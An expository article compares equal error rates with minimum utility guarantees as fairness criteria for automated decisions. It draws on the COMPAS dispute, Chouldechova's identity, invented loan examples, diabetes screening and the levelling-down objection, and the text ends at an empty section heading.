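# Minimum utility guarantees for groups as an alternative to equal error rates in automated decisions

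## What do equal error rates and minimum guarantees ask of a decision system?

Banks use statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to pick patients for tests, and some courts consult them before releasing a defendant. Mistakes in these predictions often fall more heavily on one demographic group than on another. Error-rate parity, a common test of fairness for such systems, requires mistakes to be equally frequent in every group. A less common alternative is a minimum utility guarantee, which requires the decisions to bring every group at least a set amount of benefit but doesn't directly constrain each group's error rate.

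### From a score to a decision

A bank that considers a loan application does not know whether the applicant will repay. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use this case to explain prediction-based decisions, which are yes-or-no choices that depend on a fact nobody can yet observe. The bank does know things such as the applicant's income and past debts, and a statistical model fitted to earlier borrowers converts these into a score. In the simplest case, the score is an estimate of the probability of repayment. The bank approves applicants who score above a chosen threshold and refuses the rest.

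The decision rule is the whole mapping from what the bank knows about a person to a decision. The software that implements it hardly matters for judging outcomes. Wilms and Heitz treat two rules as equivalent if, within each group, they approve the same share of people at every level of risk.

The threshold need not be 50 per cent, since it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) discusses screening for type 2 diabetes. A test takes some of the patient's time and money, while an early diagnosis makes the disease easier to manage, so patients typically benefit from screening once their risk exceeds 1.5 per cent. About 98 in 100 patients just above that threshold do not have diabetes. A sensible rule tests them anyway, because missing a case is far worse than testing a healthy person. Even a good rule will therefore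 make some foreseeable errors, and a high error rate alone does not show that a rule is bad.

### Base rates and the two error rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the system predicts. If 720 of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, the base rate is 72 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system treats as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system treats as lacking it.

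Each error rate is the share of people with a given actual outcome whom the system classed wrongly. It is easy to confuse these rates with the positive predictive value, which is the share of people classed as having the outcome who really have it. A lender whose borrowers nearly all repay has a high positive predictive value, but it may also have a high false negative rate if it turns away most of the people who would have repaid.

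The word "positive" refers only to the predicted outcome, not to whether the decision is welcome. In lending, the predicted outcome is usually repayment, so a positive decision is an approval, and a false negative is a creditworthy person who goes without a loan. In criminal justice, the predicted outcome is usually a new offence, so a positive decision is a high-risk label that can lead to detention. The person with the obvious grievance there is the false positive, who would not have reoffended. In diabetes screening, the predicted outcome is bad, but a positive decision is an offer of help. Readers therefore need to know the setting before they can tell who is worse off from a statement such as "group B has the higher false positive rate".

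### The COMPAS dispute and equalized odds

Equal error rates became a public issue when Angwin, Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a risk score called COMPAS. The company Northpointe sold the score to courts and other agencies as a forecast of whether a defendant would reoffend. As ProPublica's companion article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. For most of the analysis, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4, the top of the "low" band, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

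COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.9 per cent. It had given the same rating to 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, or 23.5 per cent. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28.0 per cent, than for white defendants, at 47.7 per cent.

Northpointe replied that the score was racially neutral, because a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's own tables, 63 per cent of the Black defendants with that label reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white defendants. ProPublica had compared error rates among defendants with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared reoffending rates among defendants with the same label, and both were right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it.

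Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with a single identity. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then, for any group and any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose an imperfect score has the same PPV in two groups whose base rates differ. The first factor on the right then differs between the groups while the second is the same, so the groups cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a cut-off of 7, after some critics had complained that ProPublica's cut-off was too low.

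The same paper shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, a gap in false positive rates between groups produces a proportional gap in the average penalty for people who never reoffend. With ProPublica's figures and a hypothetical penalty of ten months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average about two months more than white defendants who did not.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for probability scores, before anyone applies a threshold. The first condition is that a given score means the same probability in both groups. The second is that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in both groups. A score can meet both conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and it can come close to meeting them only if one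 of those cases nearly holds.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in the Broward data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent; a corrected sample gives 36.2 per cent. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding stands. A deeper objection concerns the base rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, for which its authors know of no evidence. The Broward data record arrests, and racial profiling influences who gets arrested, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out. Chouldechova's identity holds arithmetically for any recorded outcome, so it cannot be used to decide whether arrest was the right one to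 record.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, October 2016) gave error-rate parity its standard technical form. A prediction satisfies equalized odds if it is statistically independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The paper also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which in lending requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group.

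They argued for the definition partly by criticizing an older one, demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate for every group. When base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. It also lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the approval rates match. Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor, and it shifts the burden of poor prediction to the decision maker, who then has a reason to gather better data. Without such a rule, Srebro said in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

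In 2023, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues listed equal error rates among three popular families of fairness constraint and described adherence to such constraints as common practice. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) still uses equality of odds as one of two popular measures of group fairness.

Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal across groups but doesn't limit how high they can be. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it trivially. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant meets the criterion because every group has a false negative rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero.

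### A minimum in place of an equality

A minimum guarantee is based on how decisions affect people. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, assign a utility, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm, to each combination of decision and outcome. A loan decision has four combinations: approved and repaid, approved and defaulted, refused though the applicant would have repaid, and refused when the applicant would have defaulted. A group's utility is the average of these values over its members. The decision maker has its own four values, which for a bank would be profits and losses.

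Let d be a decision rule, U(d) the decision maker's expected utility under it, and Vₐ(d) the utility of group a. The problem is then to

maximise U(d) subject to Vₐ(d) ≥ t for every group a,

where t is the guaranteed minimum. The minimum may also differ from group to group. Baumann and colleagues call the condition sufficientarian, after the view in political philosophy that justice is a matter of everyone having enough. Once each group has reached t, any remaining inequality between groups is acceptable. Maximin, a neighbouring rule, has no fixed t and makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

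Equalized odds fits into the same framework. Baumann and colleagues show that, if a given decision and outcome are worth the same in every group, equalized odds requires groups to have equal average utility among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would not. The formula above averages over the whole group, so a group's base rate affects whether it reaches the minimum. It also requires a minimum rather than equality, so making a better-off group worse off (levelling down) does not help satisfy it. A designer could restrict the guarantee to people who would repay, on the grounds that only they have a moral claim to the benefit, but someone would have to defend that further ethical choice.

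### A worked loan example

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, which is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. The lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. A borrower gains 1 by repaying, loses 0.5 by defaulting, and gets 0 if the lender refuses. The lender has enough money to approve everyone.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Lender's expected gain per loan | Borrower's expected gain per loan |
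|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 300 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 500 | −1.10 | −0.05 |

For an applicant with repayment chance p, the lender expects to earn p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p exceeds two thirds. The lender therefore approves the 800 applicants at 0.9, refuses everyone else and earns 800 × 0.7 = 560. More generally, Wilms and Heitz show that a decision maker with no fairness requirement does best with one threshold for everybody, which depends only on the decision maker's own gains and losses. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) derives the same kind of cut-off.

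Borrowers break even at a lower repayment probability than the lender does. Their expected gain is p − 0.5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. At 0.9 both sides gain from the loan on average, and at 0.3 neither does. Their interests conflict at 0.6, where the applicant expects to gain 0.4 and the lender expects to lose 0.2. Group A has 200 applicants at 0.6, and group B has 300.

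| Outcome of the lender's rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (would repay) | 72% | 51% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 64.7% |
| False positive rate | 21.4% | 4.1% |
| Group utility | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The error rates come from counts of applicants. In A, 720 people would repay (540 of those at 0.9, 120 at 0.6 and 60 at 0.3), and the lender refuses 180 of them. In B, 510 would repay and the lender refuses 330. Of the people who would default, 60 of 280 in A and 20 of 490 in B get a loan. A's 600 approved borrowers gain 0.85 on average, which gives a group utility of 0.51 when averaged over all 1,000 applicants. B has only 200 approved borrowers with the same average gain, so its group utility is 0.17.

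This lender could also use Northpointe's defence, since it holds both groups to the same standard and an approval is equally reliable in each. Yet a person in B who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as a person in A who would repay. The false positive rates are harder to interpret. By the borrowers' own utilities, each false positive leaves the borrower with a loss of 0.5, so A's higher rate would be a sign of leniency only if any loan were counted as a benefit.

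In this example, group utility equals the base rate times (1 − FNR), minus half of (1 − the base rate) times FPR, so equal error rates would not make the groups equally well off. Even if B had A's error rates, which no rule using these scores could achieve, its group utility would be 0.33 against A's 0.51, because fewer of its members would repay. A minimum guarantee instead constrains group utility directly, which is currently 0.17 for B. The lender can keep its current rule if the minimum, t, is 0.17 or lower, but if t is higher it must make some loans in B on which it expects to lose money.

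## Why might equal error rates be the wrong target?

The lender in the loan example applies the same threshold to everyone, yet among people who would repay, it refuses 25 per cent in group A and 64.7 per cent in group B. Critics of error-rate parity say that sensible rules normally produce gaps like this, and that closing them can hurt some people without helping anyone. They also say that equal error rates rule out other kinds of equality that people want. Defenders have replied to all of these objections, and some of their replies are good.

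### One threshold, different error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) starts from a group's risk distribution, which is the number of its members at each probability of the outcome. The mean of the distribution is the base rate. The better the available information predicts the outcome, the further the probabilities spread from the mean towards 0 or 1. The distribution and the decision threshold together determine the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value.

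Two groups with different distributions of repayment probability will usually have different error rates under the same threshold, even if their base rates match. In an invented example, half the members of each group would repay a loan. Given the lender's information, half the applicants in the first group have a 0.9 probability of repaying and half have a 0.1 probability. In the second group, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses 10 per cent of the people who would repay in the first group, where its information is better, and 40 per cent in the second.

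A group's error rate also changes when people whose treatment nobody disputes join the group. Suppose 500 more applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying joined group B and the lender approved them all. B's false negative rate would fall from 64.7 to 34.4 per cent, even though the lender had not changed any earlier decision. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, whereas the usual legal and economic test of fairness is whether the decision maker applies the same standard to everyone at the margin, where an applicant only just passes or fails.

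Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the single threshold with a pretrial example. A court that considers preventing a crime twice as valuable as avoiding a detention should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 per cent. Under any other rule, it could switch to a threshold and detain fewer people with the same benefit to public safety. They admit several complications, including that detention might do more social harm in one group than in another, which could justify different thresholds, and that there may be too little money to help everyone who would benefit.

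A bank's best threshold for approving loans may differ from society's. In this example, the lender does best by requiring a two-thirds chance of repayment, but borrowers gain on average even when their chance is as low as one third. Infra-marginality explains why a well-chosen threshold can produce unequal error rates, but it does not show that this lender's threshold is well chosen.

### Diabetes screening

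Screening for type 2 diabetes is a clearer case because the threshold reflects the patient's own interests. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, using records of 18,000 adults from an American health survey between 2011 and 2018. They compared screening everyone whose risk was above 1.5 per cent, the level at which a test starts to be worthwhile, with using thresholds chosen to equalise false negative rates.

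| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with risk above 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| False negative rate with a 1.5% threshold | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Threshold needed for a false negative rate of 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

White patients have a higher false negative rate under the 1.5 per cent rule because a larger share of those with diabetes looked low-risk beforehand. An auditor who looked only at these rates would conclude that the rule neglects White patients. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to test White patients with risks between 0.9 and 1.5 per cent, who can expect to be worse off for it, and stop testing Asian patients with risks between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, who can expect to benefit.

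As a rough calculation, if a test breaks even at a risk of 1.5 per cent, finding a case must be worth about 67 times the cost of a test. An Asian patient at 2 per cent who misses screening then forgoes a net benefit worth a third of the test's cost, and a White patient at 1 per cent who gets screened bears a net loss of the same size. These losses are small per person because both patients are close to break-even. But they benefit nobody, since the country can afford to test every adult who should be tested.

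The problem extends beyond diabetes. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined the common practice of measuring a model's performance separately for each group. They considered several ways groups can differ. For example, risk factors may be more common in one group, or the same factors may carry a different risk. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these settings. Larger and more representative datasets would not remove the problem, because the result holds even for a model that fits the data as well as any model could.

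### What a gap can still reveal

Defenders of parity can answer that real models are seldom that good. In the invented pair of groups with equal base rates, the 40 per cent false negative rate came from poor information about one group, and Hardt and colleagues wanted parity to make lenders fix that kind of fault. Even Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), among the sharpest critics of enforcing parity, call parity measures a helpful warning when used for diagnosis in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They mention pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in minority patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and so delayed treatment.

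In the diabetes study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a model that left out race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian patients. Those with an estimated risk of 1.15 per cent had diabetes at a rate close to 2 per cent. With that model, doctors would fail to screen nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients who stood to benefit, and would screen about 9 per cent of White patients even though the expected benefit would not justify it. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem in the COMPAS data, where women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Comparing predicted with observed rates in each group tests this directly, whereas comparing error rates does not.

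Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a group's make-up explains a difference in a model's performance. The auditor reweights the whole population to resemble the group in some respect, such as age and occupation, and compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group itself. If the difference disappears, the group's make-up explains it. In tests on American census data, personal characteristics accounted for much more of the racial and ethnic differences in predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 than in predicting who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity as inputs also improved predictions for nearly every group. However, a very bad model that ignores group membership can pass this test, because it treats similar people equally badly.

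A more serious reply is that the recorded outcomes may be wrong. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes how police who patrol places with recorded crime find more crime there, which seems to justify further patrols. A study it cites produced this loop even from randomly generated crime records. Pfohl and colleagues warn that some biases cannot be detected from the data alone, so an auditor must know how they arose.

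Bias in arrest records undermines any argument that treats estimated risk as the truth, but it is a weak reason to equalise error rates. The false positive rate for COMPAS is calculated among people with no new arrest, so biased arrests distort it too, and a court that equalised it would be equalising the wrong quantity. Correcting the recorded outcomes is a better remedy. Where the direction of the bias is known, group-specific thresholds might offset it, as Wu and colleagues suggest. A minimum utility guarantee has the same weakness whenever group utility depends on records of who repaid or reoffended.

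### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues object instead to the methods designers use to reach parity. They imagine an AI system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the system identifies, or one minus the false negative rate. The hospital first relabels some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with the system's least confident predictions. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and at some point the hospital decides it can't accept any more. If a gap remains, it can still reach parity by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but those patients then lose follow-up care without any Black patient gaining it.

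Requiring equal error rates can lower recall for the better-served group even if nobody intends it. Parity doesn't specify what the shared error rate should be, so designers usually choose the most accurate rule that satisfies it. Changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these cases. The most accurate way to reach parity is therefore to raise recall in the worse-served group and lower it in the other, because closing the gap only by raising recall in the worse-served group would mean overriding fairly confident predictions.

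The same thing happens in the loan example if a regulator requires equal false negative rates. The lender's cheapest first step is to approve all 300 applicants in B who have a 0.6 chance of repaying. This lowers B's false negative rate to 29.4 per cent, still above A's 25 per cent. Closing the rest of the gap from B's side would mean lending to people with a 0.3 chance of repaying, who would be worse off on average. The lender does better by refusing about 35 of A's best applicants, chosen at random. The lender loses about 25 in profit, those applicants lose an expected 30 in benefit, and B gains nothing from the refusals.

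Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, to see how common it is for fairness methods to make results worse for some groups. Both toolkits narrowed the gaps between the sexes by improving results for one and worsening them for the other. Standard reports often give only the size of the gap, so readers would not see that one sex was worse off. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most of the fairness methods tested lowered average recall in every group.

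A drop for the better-off group counts as levelling down only if it wasn't needed to help the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on a standard income dataset. They used a minimum rate constraint to raise women's selection rate to the level that parity had produced, while leaving men's rate unchanged and keeping more accuracy. At least on that dataset, lowering men's rate had achieved parity but had not been needed to help women.

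Strict egalitarians would accept the loss anyway, because they hold that equality is good in itself, even when it benefits nobody. This view is more common than its reputation in philosophy suggests. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, cite an experiment in which 31 per cent of subjects were willing to choose a more equal division of payoffs that made someone worse off and no one better off.

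A more practical defence is that levelling down can bring about social change. When same-sex couples could not marry in Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled, and campaigners for same-sex marriage welcomed this as pressure for reform. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a developer could similarly degrade a model for a company's most valuable customers until the company fixed it for everyone else. Removing an entrenched advantage can also justify a loss, as when a college cuts funding for men's teams because it cannot afford to fund women's sport at the same level.

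These reasons support deliberate acts that have a stated aim and usually last for a limited time. When an algorithm lowers recall because that is the easiest way to satisfy a formula, the reduction serves no such aim, and nobody may notice it. The defence is weakest in medicine, where finding one patient's cancer does not disadvantage other patients unless follow-up care is scarce.

### When the constraint harms the group it should protect

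Levelling down can even harm the worse-off group. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) studies a bank that maximises revenue but must approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. In one example, scaled here to 300 applicants per group, group C has 200 people with a 75% chance of repaying and 100 with a 25% chance. Group D has 100 people who will certainly repay and 200 who certainly will not. The bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. Without that requirement, it lends to 200 people in C and 100 in D.

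If every loan is worth the same to a borrower, D is the worse-off group. But its false negative rate is zero, while the bank refuses 25 of the 175 people in C who would repay, so C counts as the disadvantaged group under equal opportunity. To help C, the bank would have to lend to C's 100 riskiest applicants, at an expected loss of 125. Instead, it equalizes the error rates by refusing about 14 of the certain repayers in D, which costs only 14 and lowers D's approval rate from 1/3 to 2/7.

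The example does not depend on counting a defaulted loan as a benefit, which may seem odd. If only repaid loans count, C's average benefit is 0.50 and D's is 0.33, so D is still worse off. The problem comes from judging each group only by how its good borrowers are treated, when D has far fewer of them.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that the constraint never lowers the worse-off group's welfare if the group that is worse off by the fairness measure is also worse off in real utility, provided that loans benefit borrowers on average. The bank moves both groups to a common level of the measure between their starting points, and everyone in the worse-off group who would have had a loan without the constraint still gets one. Groups A and B satisfy the condition, since B has both the higher false negative rate and the lower utility. Equal opportunity raises B's utility from 0.17 to 0.29.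 Parity can therefore help the worse-off group, but no one can be confident that it will without knowing the borrowers' utilities at least roughly.

### When narrowing a gap requires more errors

Liang and colleagues ask how far a designer can narrow the gap in error between two groups before both become worse off. They measure each group's error as its average loss from the decisions. One rule beats another if neither group's error is higher and the gap is no wider, and at least one of these three is strictly smaller. The rules that no other rule beats form the fairness-accuracy frontier.

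The shape of this frontier depends on the information available. Suppose a hospital finds the best rule for group R and the best rule for group S. The inputs are "group-balanced" if R has the lower error under R's best rule and S has the lower error under S's. The hospital can then close the gap between the groups' error rates by moving from one rule toward the other, which lowers one group's errors and raises the other's. In that situation, concern for fairness can never justify a policy that raises both groups' errors.

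The inputs are "group-skewed" if one group has the higher error even under the rule that suits it best. This could happen if a hospital keeps more accurate records on its richer patients. Once the hospital has adopted the best rule for its poorer patients, it can narrow the gap further only by making more errors for both groups. Anyone who insists on exact parity must accept those errors or get better data. Liang and colleagues found that one of the two healthcare datasets they examined was skewed. In the other, the groups' errors were equal under each group's best rule, so there was no such conflict.

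### Allowing a tolerance

Parity can be approximate. Wu and colleagues propose that designers minimise a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a tolerance of each other, such as five percentage points. They claim that a solution will then exist and that overall accuracy can be higher. Guaranteeing a solution adds little, since a rule that refuses everyone already achieves exact parity, but the loan example shows that accuracy can be higher.

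| | No requirement | Equal false negative rates | Within five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, A | 25% | 29.4% | 25% |
| False negative rate, B | 64.7% | 29.4% | 30% |
| Loans in A | 600 | 565 | 600 |
| Loans in B | 200 | 500 | 495 |
| Utility of A | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Utility of B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Lender's earnings | 560 | 475 | 501 |

The tolerance spares the 35 good applicants in A but means five fewer loans for B. This is a strong answer to the levelling-down objection, though it works so well here because the harm happened to come from closing the last part of the gap.

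Wu and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to a tolerance, which is that designers generally know which group it will disadvantage. If a bank already refuses creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones, a five-point margin permits it to continue. Reversing the margin to favour Black applicants would invite a legal challenge as race-based affirmative action. Like exact parity, a tolerance doesn't limit how high error rates can be, so false negative rates of 90 and 94 per cent would satisfy a five-point margin.

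### Equalities that cannot all hold

Even a perfectly executed parity rule has to give something up, because of Chouldechova's identity. It follows from a simple count. In a group with base rate p, the true positives make up a share p(1 − FNR) of all members, and the false positives make up (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of the first to the second is PPV/(1 − PPV), so

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR.

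When two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their predictive values also differ, except in special cases such as a rule that makes no false positives. In Broward, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If a score had a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent in each group, a high-risk label would be right 69 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 58 per cent of the time for white defendants. This would resolve ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates but give Northpointe grounds to complain about unequal predictive values.

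*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that as long as the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of equality tests and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. Adding more tests does not remove the problem, and neither does allowing small tolerances if the underlying difference is large enough. However, the paper's standard is so strict that it counts every difference between the groups as potential unfairness, including the higher diabetes risk of Asian patients, which a doctor ought to act on.

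Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, describe how all the equalities could hold despite the impossibility result, which assumes that base rates are fixed. People may change their behaviour in response to a fine or a reward, so an institution could equalise its error rates and then adjust the size of the fine for each group until both groups complied equally often. But the same decision may then have different consequences for members of different groups. The approach also needs an outcome that people can choose, which rules out most of medicine.

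Minimums avoid the conflict because they don't tie one group's figures to another's. Suppose a regulator required a predictive value of at least 55 per cent, a false positive rate of at most 30 per cent and a false negative rate of at most 35 per cent in every group. The imaginary Broward score meets all three, with predictive values of 69 and 58 per cent. The identity still applies within each group, but the difference in base rates now means that one group exceeds the minimum predictive value by more than the other.

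Both predictive value requirements and utility guarantees have limits. If the regulator raised the required predictive value to 60 per cent and the false negative rate stayed at 35 per cent, the false positive rate for white defendants would have to fall below 28 per cent, and the score might not be accurate enough to achieve that. The lender can raise group B's utility to at most 0.29, by approving everyone at 0.9 and 0.6. A regulator who promised B 0.35 could not deliver it by changing who receives a loan. Someone would have to make the loans cheaper or improve the applicants' chances of repaying them.

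## What changes when a minimum guarantee replaces equal error rates?

A regulator who replaces equal error rates with a minimum utility guarantee makes two changes. First, the regulator measures how much decisions benefit each group instead of how often they are wrong. Second, each group must reach a set level, but the groups no longer have to match. A regulator could make either change without the other, although people often treat them as a single reform. Each change addresses a different objection to parity.

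### Measures and patterns

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) separates the choice of measure from the choice of pattern. A measure M is any figure an auditor can calculate for a group, such as its selection rate, recall or expected utility. A pattern is a condition on those figures. Equality requires M(a) = M(b) for every pair of groups, and a minimum requires M(a) to be above a threshold for every group. Two measures and two patterns give four combinations, shown here for the lender with groups A and B.

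| | Measure: errors | Measure: utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: equality | The lender refuses the same share of would-be repayers in A and B | Applicants in A and B gain the same amount on average |
| Pattern: minimum | The lender refuses at most 30% of would-be repayers in either group | Applicants in each group gain at least 0.20 on average |

Equal opportunity belongs in the top left cell, and the minimum rate constraints of Mittelstadt and colleagues belong in the bottom left. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) states such a constraint as a limit on harm. A harm such as missing out on follow-up care must stay below a level h in every group, which is the same as keeping it below h in the group that suffers it most.

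Requiring equality causes levelling down, so a regulator who replaces error rates with utility but still requires equality does not get rid of it. In the loan example, the change makes it much worse. B's average utility cannot rise above 0.29, because further loans to B would harm borrowers on average. A lender required to equalize the two averages would therefore have to lower A's from 0.51 to 0.29, and the cheapest way is to refuse about 259 of A's 600 best applicants. Under equal false negative rates, the lender would refuse only about 35 of them.

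Replacing equality with a minimum, but still applying it to error rates, leaves a different problem. Suppose the regulator requires a recall of at least 75 per cent in each group, which A already meets. Approving everyone in B with a 0.9 or 0.6 chance of repaying brings B's recall to 70.6 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, the lender must also approve 75 applicants with a 0.3 chance. That costs it another 82.5 and lowers B's utility slightly, from 0.290 to 0.286. Recall rises because some of these borrowers repay, and the larger number who default do not affect it. A utility minimum would never force the lender to make these loans, because they lower B's utility.

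The same mistake could do more damage in medicine. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, imagines a hospital choosing which cancer patients will get a new drug. All of them expect to live one more year. Losses are measured in disability-adjusted life years, which count healthy time lost to illness or early death. A patient who takes the drug without side effects loses nothing, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a patient who suffers side effects loses 0.8. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50 per cent, and the hospital treats everyone above that level.

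Patients from a minority group are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. If it had to treat equal shares of both groups, it might give the drug to minority patients with a 40 per cent chance of avoiding side effects. Their expected loss would be 0.48 with the drug and 0.40 without it. If the hospital also withheld the drug from some majority patients who would benefit, both groups would be worse off. Baumann changes both the measure and the pattern by asking which rule gives the worse-off group the highest expected utility. With these numbers, it is the hospital's original rule.

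### How equal utility becomes equal error rates

To derive error-rate parity from equal utility, Baumann and colleagues arrange the values of the four combinations of decision and outcome in a utility matrix. For borrowers in the loan example, it looks like this:

| | Would repay (y = 1) | Would default (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lender approves (x = 1) | w₁₁ = 1 | w₁₀ = −0.5 |
| Lender refuses (x = 0) | w₀₁ = 0 | w₀₀ = 0 |

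The utility of one applicant is

u = w₁₁xy + w₁₀x(1 − y) + w₀₁(1 − x)y + w₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y).

For any applicant, three of the four terms vanish and the formula picks out one cell of the table. Now take only the people who would repay. Setting y = 1 leaves

u = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁)x.

The average of x among these people is the share the lender approves, or 1 − FNR. Their average utility in a given group is therefore

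w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁)(1 − FNR).

If the weights are the same in both groups, and approval makes some difference to a person who would repay, then the two averages are equal exactly when the false negative rates are equal. Among people who would default, setting y = 0 gives an average of

w₀₀ + (w₁₀ − w₀₀) × FPR,

so equal utility in this subgroup means equal false positive rates. Requiring both equalities gives equalized odds.

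Under the lender's original rule, would-be repayers have an average utility of 0.75 in group A and 0.35 in group B, while would-be defaulters average −0.11 in A and −0.02 in B. Equalized odds would close both gaps, but not the gap between the groups' overall averages.

The derivation depends on two moral assumptions, one of which is about whom to compare. Baumann and colleagues use the term "claim differentiator" for the feature that separates people with different moral claims to a benefit. Equal opportunity uses the outcome as this feature and compares only people who would repay, so harm to defaulters does not count.

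The other assumption is that a given decision and outcome give the same utility in every group. Suppose instead that applicants in B have no other bank to turn to, so that a refusal lowers a would-be repayer's utility by 0.5 in B but not at all in A. With a false negative rate of 29.4 per cent in both groups, would-be repayers would have an average utility of 0.71 in A and 0.56 in B. To make them equally well off, the lender would have to keep B's false negative rate at two thirds of A's.

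Parity has a practical advantage over a minimum guarantee. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not affect whether two averages are equal. A regulator can therefore require equal false negative rates without knowing how much a loan is worth to anyone, as long as it is worth the same in both groups. A minimum of 0.20 has no meaning until someone fixes the utility scale, so replacing parity with a minimum makes it more important to measure utility well.

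### Sufficientarian and maximin criteria

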